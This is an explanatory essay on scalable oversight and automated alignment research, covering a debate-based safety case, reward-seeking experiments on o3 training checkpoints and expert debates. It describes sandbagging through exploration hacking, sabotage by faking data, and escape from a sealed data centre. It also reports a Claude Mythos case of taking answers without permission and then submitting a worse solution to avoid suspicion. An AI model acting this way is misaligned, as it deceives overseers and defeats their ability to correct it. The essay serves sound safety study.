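In the most ambitious version of the chain, AI agents do the alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a plan in which Agent 0, which people have checked, helps work out how to align Agent 1 and gathers evidence about whether Agent 1 is secretly pursuing its own goals. If the evidence is good enough, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on. The hope is that each agent is close enough in ability to the next one to solve that agent's alignment problems.

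The paper argues that this could end in disaster even if no agent ever tries to sabotage the work. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. At each stage, somebody has to judge how likely it is that the next agent is safe.
2. That judgment depends on questions about which people are systematically wrong, such as how much a test of honesty reveals about behaviour in real use.
3. Agents trained on human approval will therefore make mistakes that people don't notice.
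4. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Here, people may release a dangerous agent before anyone finds the mistake.

Human researchers make mistakes of this kind, too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance, the ether, until experiments and a new theory led them to abandon the idea. The paper gives several reasons to expect AI mistakes to be harder to catch. Training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Agents also make mistakes that wouldn't occur to a person, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model being tested can read it. They can produce far more research than people can review, and some of their arguments may eventually be too hard for people to follow.

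Combining the results is also a problem. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the next agent is scheming, and ten papers each report that it isn't. Each paper would always report this if the agent were honest, and half the time if it were scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance that the agent is scheming falls to about 0.02%. But suppose they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that would make every paper report no scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 2.5%, a hundred times higher, and ninety more papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce it. As with the health ministry's report, checking each part separately would reveal nothing wrong.

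Progress on problems that researchers can measure is the best evidence on the other side. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against ten known faults, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. The agents' best methods reduced all ten on a test they had never seen, and the improvements carried over to larger models. On the seven faults for which 28 experienced researchers proposed methods, the agents' best method also beat the best human one. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. Still, each agent cost about $4 an hour, and starting from a human idea didn't improve its results.

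The researchers chose these faults partly because a benchmark could show whether a method worked. This avoids the danger that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes. The longer version of their work, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), acknowledges that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. So the two papers largely agree about what agents can do now, but they leave open how much of the work of making a superintelligent system safe will consist of problems whose solutions can be scored.

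Anthropic suggests that if agents find much better methods for learning from weak supervision, developers could use those methods to train agents to judge vaguer questions, such as whether a research project is worth doing. But the developers would need to know that a method that worked on chat, mathematics and code also works on those questions. They couldn't measure its PGR there, because that requires correct answers, and the agents' best method had already failed to carry over to Claude Sonnet 4.

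*Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes testing agents on finished research projects whose results came out after the agents' training cutoff. An agent would get the notes and code from partway through a project and continue the work, and researchers would compare its conclusions with the project's eventual findings. Another proposal is to have agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check properly. A second agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research, and the studies would score well if the predictions were right. But if all the original papers relied on the same false theory, studies that condensed them faithfully would lead the second agent to the same false conclusions and score just as well.

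## From a sound protocol to a safe system

Before a company could rely on a debate protocol, even one with a flawless proof, somebody would have to show that training produces a model that follows the honest strategy and that the model keeps following it in use. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which researchers at UK AISI wrote in 2025, works out what such an argument would need. Earlier sketches argued that a system was too weak or too closely controlled to cause a disaster, while this one argues that the system wouldn't cause one even if it could.

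### An agent in a sealed data centre

The researchers imagine an agent that is slightly better than people at AI research and works in an offline data centre. Developers send it a question, such as how a program that operates a computer should store its context. The agent does one or two weeks of human work in perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking data. The researchers leave out questions that involve value judgments, such as those about donor kidneys or fish farms.

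The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as anyone can play it.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. While the agent is in use, its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. In this setting, an agent with an error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

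The evidence for the steps behind these claims is uneven:

| Step | Proved | Measured | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty is the best strategy | Yes, for stable arguments | Very little | Most useful questions have stable arguments |
| Training finds that strategy | A good strategy exists, and simpler games are quick to solve | Whether scores have levelled off | Ordinary training gets there, and models don't hold back |
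| Human input is good | Nothing | People's accuracy where there is an answer key | Systematic errors are small elsewhere |
| Continued training keeps the agent honest | A limit on total losses if the reward is accurate | Nothing yet | No small number of actions can do great harm |

The argument that honesty wins relies on an imaginary process, M, which lays out every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge rule on each path. M would take too much computation to run, but the theorems show that debate can roughly reproduce its conclusions. The safety case also needs the claim that M is usually right.

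M can go wrong when a word changes its meaning partway through an argument. Suppose Alice claims that a training method will work on a company's next model. She splits this into "the method works on large models" and "the next model is large". Experiments support the first statement for models with ten billion parameters, and the next model, with a trillion, is large. A person who judges each statement alone will find it true, but the conclusion may be false. Cross-examination can expose this trick, but prover-estimator debate, the protocol the researchers had in mind, doesn't include cross-examination.

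No theorem can guarantee good human input either. In training, a model would usually stand in for the human judge, and it might deliberately misrepresent people to help the agent. The researchers suggest using a model too weak to scheme, which seems feasible because predicting people's answers to small questions doesn't take superhuman ability. They expect that showing the people themselves are accurate will be one of the hardest parts of the case.

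The claim about training is weaker still. The debaters have to reach a global equilibrium, where neither could do better with any other policy, but training mostly compares a policy with slight variations on it. Two debaters might settle into arguing about statistics because they lose when they clumsily look for errors in each other's code, even though a debater who had mastered that skill would win. Algorithms can quickly solve related games when the players' options fit in a table, but a language model's options don't, and the researchers who cite this evidence call it weak.

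### Why a model might hold back

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model tries. Suppose a debating model knows a winning type of counterargument and would normally use it in one debate out of 1,000. In a million training debates it would use the counterargument about 1,000 times, and the rewards would make it more common. The model could prevent this by deliberately avoiding the counterargument, which is called exploration hacking. If it used the counterargument only once in a billion debates, there would be about a 0.1% chance that the million training debates ever rewarded it.

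A model might hold back if it had learned a goal that its developers didn't intend and could predict that training would change it. It might also hold back to keep people from learning about a type of argument that exposes its tricks. In self-play both debaters are the same model, so both may avoid the argument, and their scores will then level off as if they had found the best strategy.

The safety case therefore needs evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards, which the researchers call an exploration guarantee. One idea is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, she was probably playing close to her best, though Bob may be holding back for the same reasons she might. Another is to take many samples from a model the developers trust and use the best ones to estimate how well the agent should be able to do. The researchers say nobody yet knows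 how to get a robust guarantee. They still prefer this problem to searching for hidden motives, because missed reward is easier to define than scheming.

### Where single mistakes are cheap

In the third claim, the developers keep training the agent while they use it. Debates judge everything it does, and it retrains after every k decisions. Let L be the most that any one decision can lose. If the reward is perfect, then over T decisions the agent's total shortfall, compared with an aligned agent's, is at most a constant multiple of

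L × k × √T

Suppose the agent makes a million decisions and retrains after every ten. Leaving out the constant, the limit is 10 × 1,000 × L = 10,000L. If a decision can waste at most £50 of computing time, the limit is £500,000, or 50p per decision, which a company might well accept. But the same limit would be worthless if a decision could let the agent copy itself out of the data centre, because it would allow up to 10,000 escapes.

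The reward won't be perfect either. If debate leaves wrong answers in a fraction ε′ of cases, the limit rises by L × ε′ × T. With ε′ at 1%, this adds another 10,000 times L, and the added amount grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

The fourth claim holds only if sabotage takes many bad actions. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate ε is 0.5%, and producing a convincing fake paper takes 20 bad actions. The agent takes five bad actions per run on average, and if they occur at random, the chance of 20 or more in one run is about one in three million. But an agent that could choose when to take bad actions might concentrate them in certain runs. Over 100 runs, the same error rate allows 500 bad actions, enough to sabotage 25 papers. Resetting the data centre makes it harder to coordinate across runs, though copies of one model might pick the same occasions without communicating.

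The researchers can't tell where human judgment will fail, so they assume that every remaining error does as much harm as it can. This caution is suitable, though it makes the case depend on how the developers use the papers. The developers would soon notice a mistake in a paper about storing context. But AI research also includes papers that conclude the next model is safe to release, and acting on one could be a single, irreversible mistake.

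The paper accepts that the most dangerous systems probably won't meet the low-stakes condition. It suggests running debates on many candidate actions before the agent carries one out, which would lower the risk but not remove it. It also raises the possibility that early systems could do useful alignment research under careful conditions. It concludes that the argument is "not that strong with current techniques".

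### Right answers for the wrong reasons

An accurate reward teaches a model which behaviour scores well, but several motives can produce the same behaviour. A model might answer honestly because it values honesty, because honest answers earn reward, or because it wants to avoid being changed until it has more power. Models with these different motives would get the same score in training but might act differently once nobody was grading them.

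Simpler systems have made this kind of mistake without any hidden motive. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin but had learned only to run to the right, and a program for detecting pneumonia that had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray. The paper itself studies reward-seeking, in which a model forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them.

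To measure it, the researchers gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents that described the grader as rewarding task completion by any means and OpenAI's leadership as valuing honesty. They trained the other copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They didn't put the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

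The models came from different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. This is how often they broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

If the late model had cared only about what OpenAI's leadership wanted, the difference would have been negative. The choice was often explicit in the model's reasoning.

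The researchers found a similar trend across 14 coding evaluations that used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. Later models sided more with the grader against users or developers. When the documents instead set two parties other than the grader against each other, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little over the run, so it is unlikely that the later models had just become more responsive to the documents. In a separate test, an open model that had learned to cheat on its tasks shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

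These results don't show how o3 behaved after safety training, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks. But Højmark and colleagues doubt that standard safety training would be enough. A reward-seeker that predicts its grader correctly gives developers nothing to penalise, and it may do well on a safety test because it has recognised the test. Højmark and colleagues cite a case Anthropic reported, in which a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission and then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. UK AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

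A reward-seeker would probably be an excellent debater, because it would try any strategy that might win, and it would be honest if honesty won. It might even behave well in the sealed data centre, where debate is used to judge every action. But it would become dangerous if it believed that nobody was grading it, or that one action could put it in control of its own reward. The low-stakes safety case doesn't rely on good motives, so it can tolerate bad ones to some extent but can't cover an agent that people have to trust with a decisive action.

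Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as companies do more reinforcement learning, because working out what the grader will reward is a general strategy that scores well in many environments. More varied training could strengthen this advantage. Suppose developers run 10,000 training attempts. If all of them are on one type of task, a trick that works only there has 10,000 chances to earn a reward. If they are spread evenly over 100 types, each such trick has 100 chances, while working out what the grader will reward still has 10,000.

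Seeking reward and doing what the developers intended both work in every environment, so training on a variety of environments should favour both. Where a grader is mistaken, though, the reward-seeking model scores higher. Scalable oversight would help by making such mistakes rarer. But if the grader were never mistaken, both models would score the same, and training could not favour the one with the better motive.

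### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026 Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of attempts to build superintelligence, for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. They took turns stating beliefs they expected the other to reject, and raised a hand higher the more they disagreed (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Yudkowsky began by saying that current human institutions, or any similar to them, probably could not align superintelligence, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

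Yudkowsky sets out his position more fully in *The Problem* (2025), an essay he wrote with Bensinger, tanagrabeast and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that AI won't stop at human ability, that superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, and that those goals will very likely be wrong. They expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. On this view, more accurate verdicts from a judge would be of limited use, because the main problem is the goals the system ends up with.

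Irving told 80,000 Hours that "none of the methods people are applying definitely work at scale". He is hopeful partly because alignment is at most about 25 years old as a field and researchers have explored only a few approaches. The missing mathematics may also turn out to be fairly shallow, in which case good theorists with AI help might make progress in months.

He also thinks a well-designed contest can restrain a very capable player. His example is Robert Moses, the New York official who gave himself power through obscure clauses in the bills he wrote. Legislators noticed the clauses only after passing the bills, but an opponent as skilled as Moses could have pointed them out before the vote. This is the basic idea of debate, and it is a good reason to think people can limit what an AI does without matching its ability. But the opponent has to want to expose the clause, and two copies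 of one model might both prefer to leave it in.

Irving and Yudkowsky are closer on policy than on the difficulty of the problem. Irving says the right time to slow AI development is now, or some time ago. Bensinger and colleagues think a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert catastrophe. The main disagreement is over whether researchers working in institutions like today's could use the extra time to solve the problem. Irving mostly argues that nobody has tried hard enough to know, which supports doing the research more than it supports expecting the research to succeed.

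In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, calls most present models "pretty well aligned". He says he would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection over what a typical person would want, though it would be close. He also says he is very worried about future models. These judgments are compatible because today's good behaviour comes from training that people can still largely supervise, a point Irving makes too.

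Christiano, another of debate's inventors, now thinks there is much less time to find out. He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if companies don't slow down. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will work out a solution while they rapidly improve. That plan resembles the low-stakes safety case, in which early agents do the research that later ones need, except that nobody has yet completed the safety case for the early agents.

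### Is it capability research?

Critics can object that scalable oversight makes AI more powerful as well as easier to supervise. Companies struggle to train models on vague tasks such as planning because they can't grade the results reliably, and a better grader removes that obstacle. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, for instance, training against a critic slightly raised the solver's best score.

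Irving largely accepts this. He expects companies to push models well past human level by trying different ways for models to supervise models and keeping whatever works. But he argues that the same trial and error won't reliably produce aligned models, because failures of alignment can be harder to notice than failures of capability. He recalls that an early version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, seemed superhuman when it played against itself but lost badly to a human. Its developers noticed, changed something and tried again. A model that has learned to deceive its supervisors may give no such warning before it does something irreversible.

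To illustrate the point, he supposes that 20% of new models turn out weak because of a flaw in their supervision, and 20% try to take over for the same reason. A weak model delays the company a little. But over five generations, the chance that no model tries to take over is about 33% (0.8⁵).

This is a good reply for research on failures that companies wouldn't otherwise notice, such as obfuscated arguments or exploration hacking. It is a weaker defence of work that makes graders more accurate on tasks customers pay for, since companies will do that anyway. Even safety research can make matters worse if it leads developers to think they understand a system better than they do. If a debate protocol worked well for two generations of models, a company might train a third that it would otherwise have postponed.

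### Who would pay for it

The opposite worry is that careful oversight costs more than a company in a race will spend. Irving thinks the methods that work for alignment may be slower and more expensive than those that don't, and mentions a factor of two to ten as significant but not fatal. If the agent in the sealed data centre worked ten times slower, its 12-hour run would take five days. That would still be faster than the one or two weeks a person would need, but a rival that skipped the oversight could produce ten papers in the same time.

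Some oversight pays for itself. A company loses customers if its models cheat on their work, so it has a reason to buy a critic that prevents cheating. In the experiments with weak judges, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message, so a useful check doesn't need a long debate. Protection against rare or hidden failures is harder to fund because it makes no visible difference to the product until something goes wrong.

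Irving's answer is coordination, because during a temporary pause, or under even mild pressure from governments, companies could use methods that would ruin them in an open race. He believes that fewer than ten people, including the heads of the leading companies and of a few countries, could agree to slow down if they wanted to. He concedes that the burden wouldn't fall equally on every company, that checking compliance abroad would take inspections, and that none of the companies' leaders want to hear the argument for slowing down unilaterally. If the number of people really is that small, their lack of trust in one another is a bigger obstacle than the burden of oversight.

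### What companies use now

Irving believes all the leading companies practise a version of scalable oversight found by trial and error, with no theory to show which of the many possible algorithms will still work on stronger models. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that, as of October 2026, there was no documented case of a leading company using protocols such as debate in production. But companies publish little about how they train their models, so this is only weak evidence that nobody uses a stricter protocol.

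The audit paper gives some idea of what happens in practice. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work, completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another copy produced. Roon added that people were still reading the code one or one and a half generations earlier.

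Having a second model read the first one's work is a simple form of AI-assisted oversight, but it lacks most of what the safety case requires. Asking a copy of the model to read some code doesn't by itself give the copy a reason to look for faults or establish how many it will miss. Much of the work under review also shapes the next model, so an undetected mistake can persist after the project ends.

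The paper proposes that independent auditors pick pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If they can't, work that depends on the research stops until they can. The audits would show whether anyone understands the code and the experiments. They wouldn't require anyone to explain why the finished model behaves as it does, which the industry doesn't currently understand.
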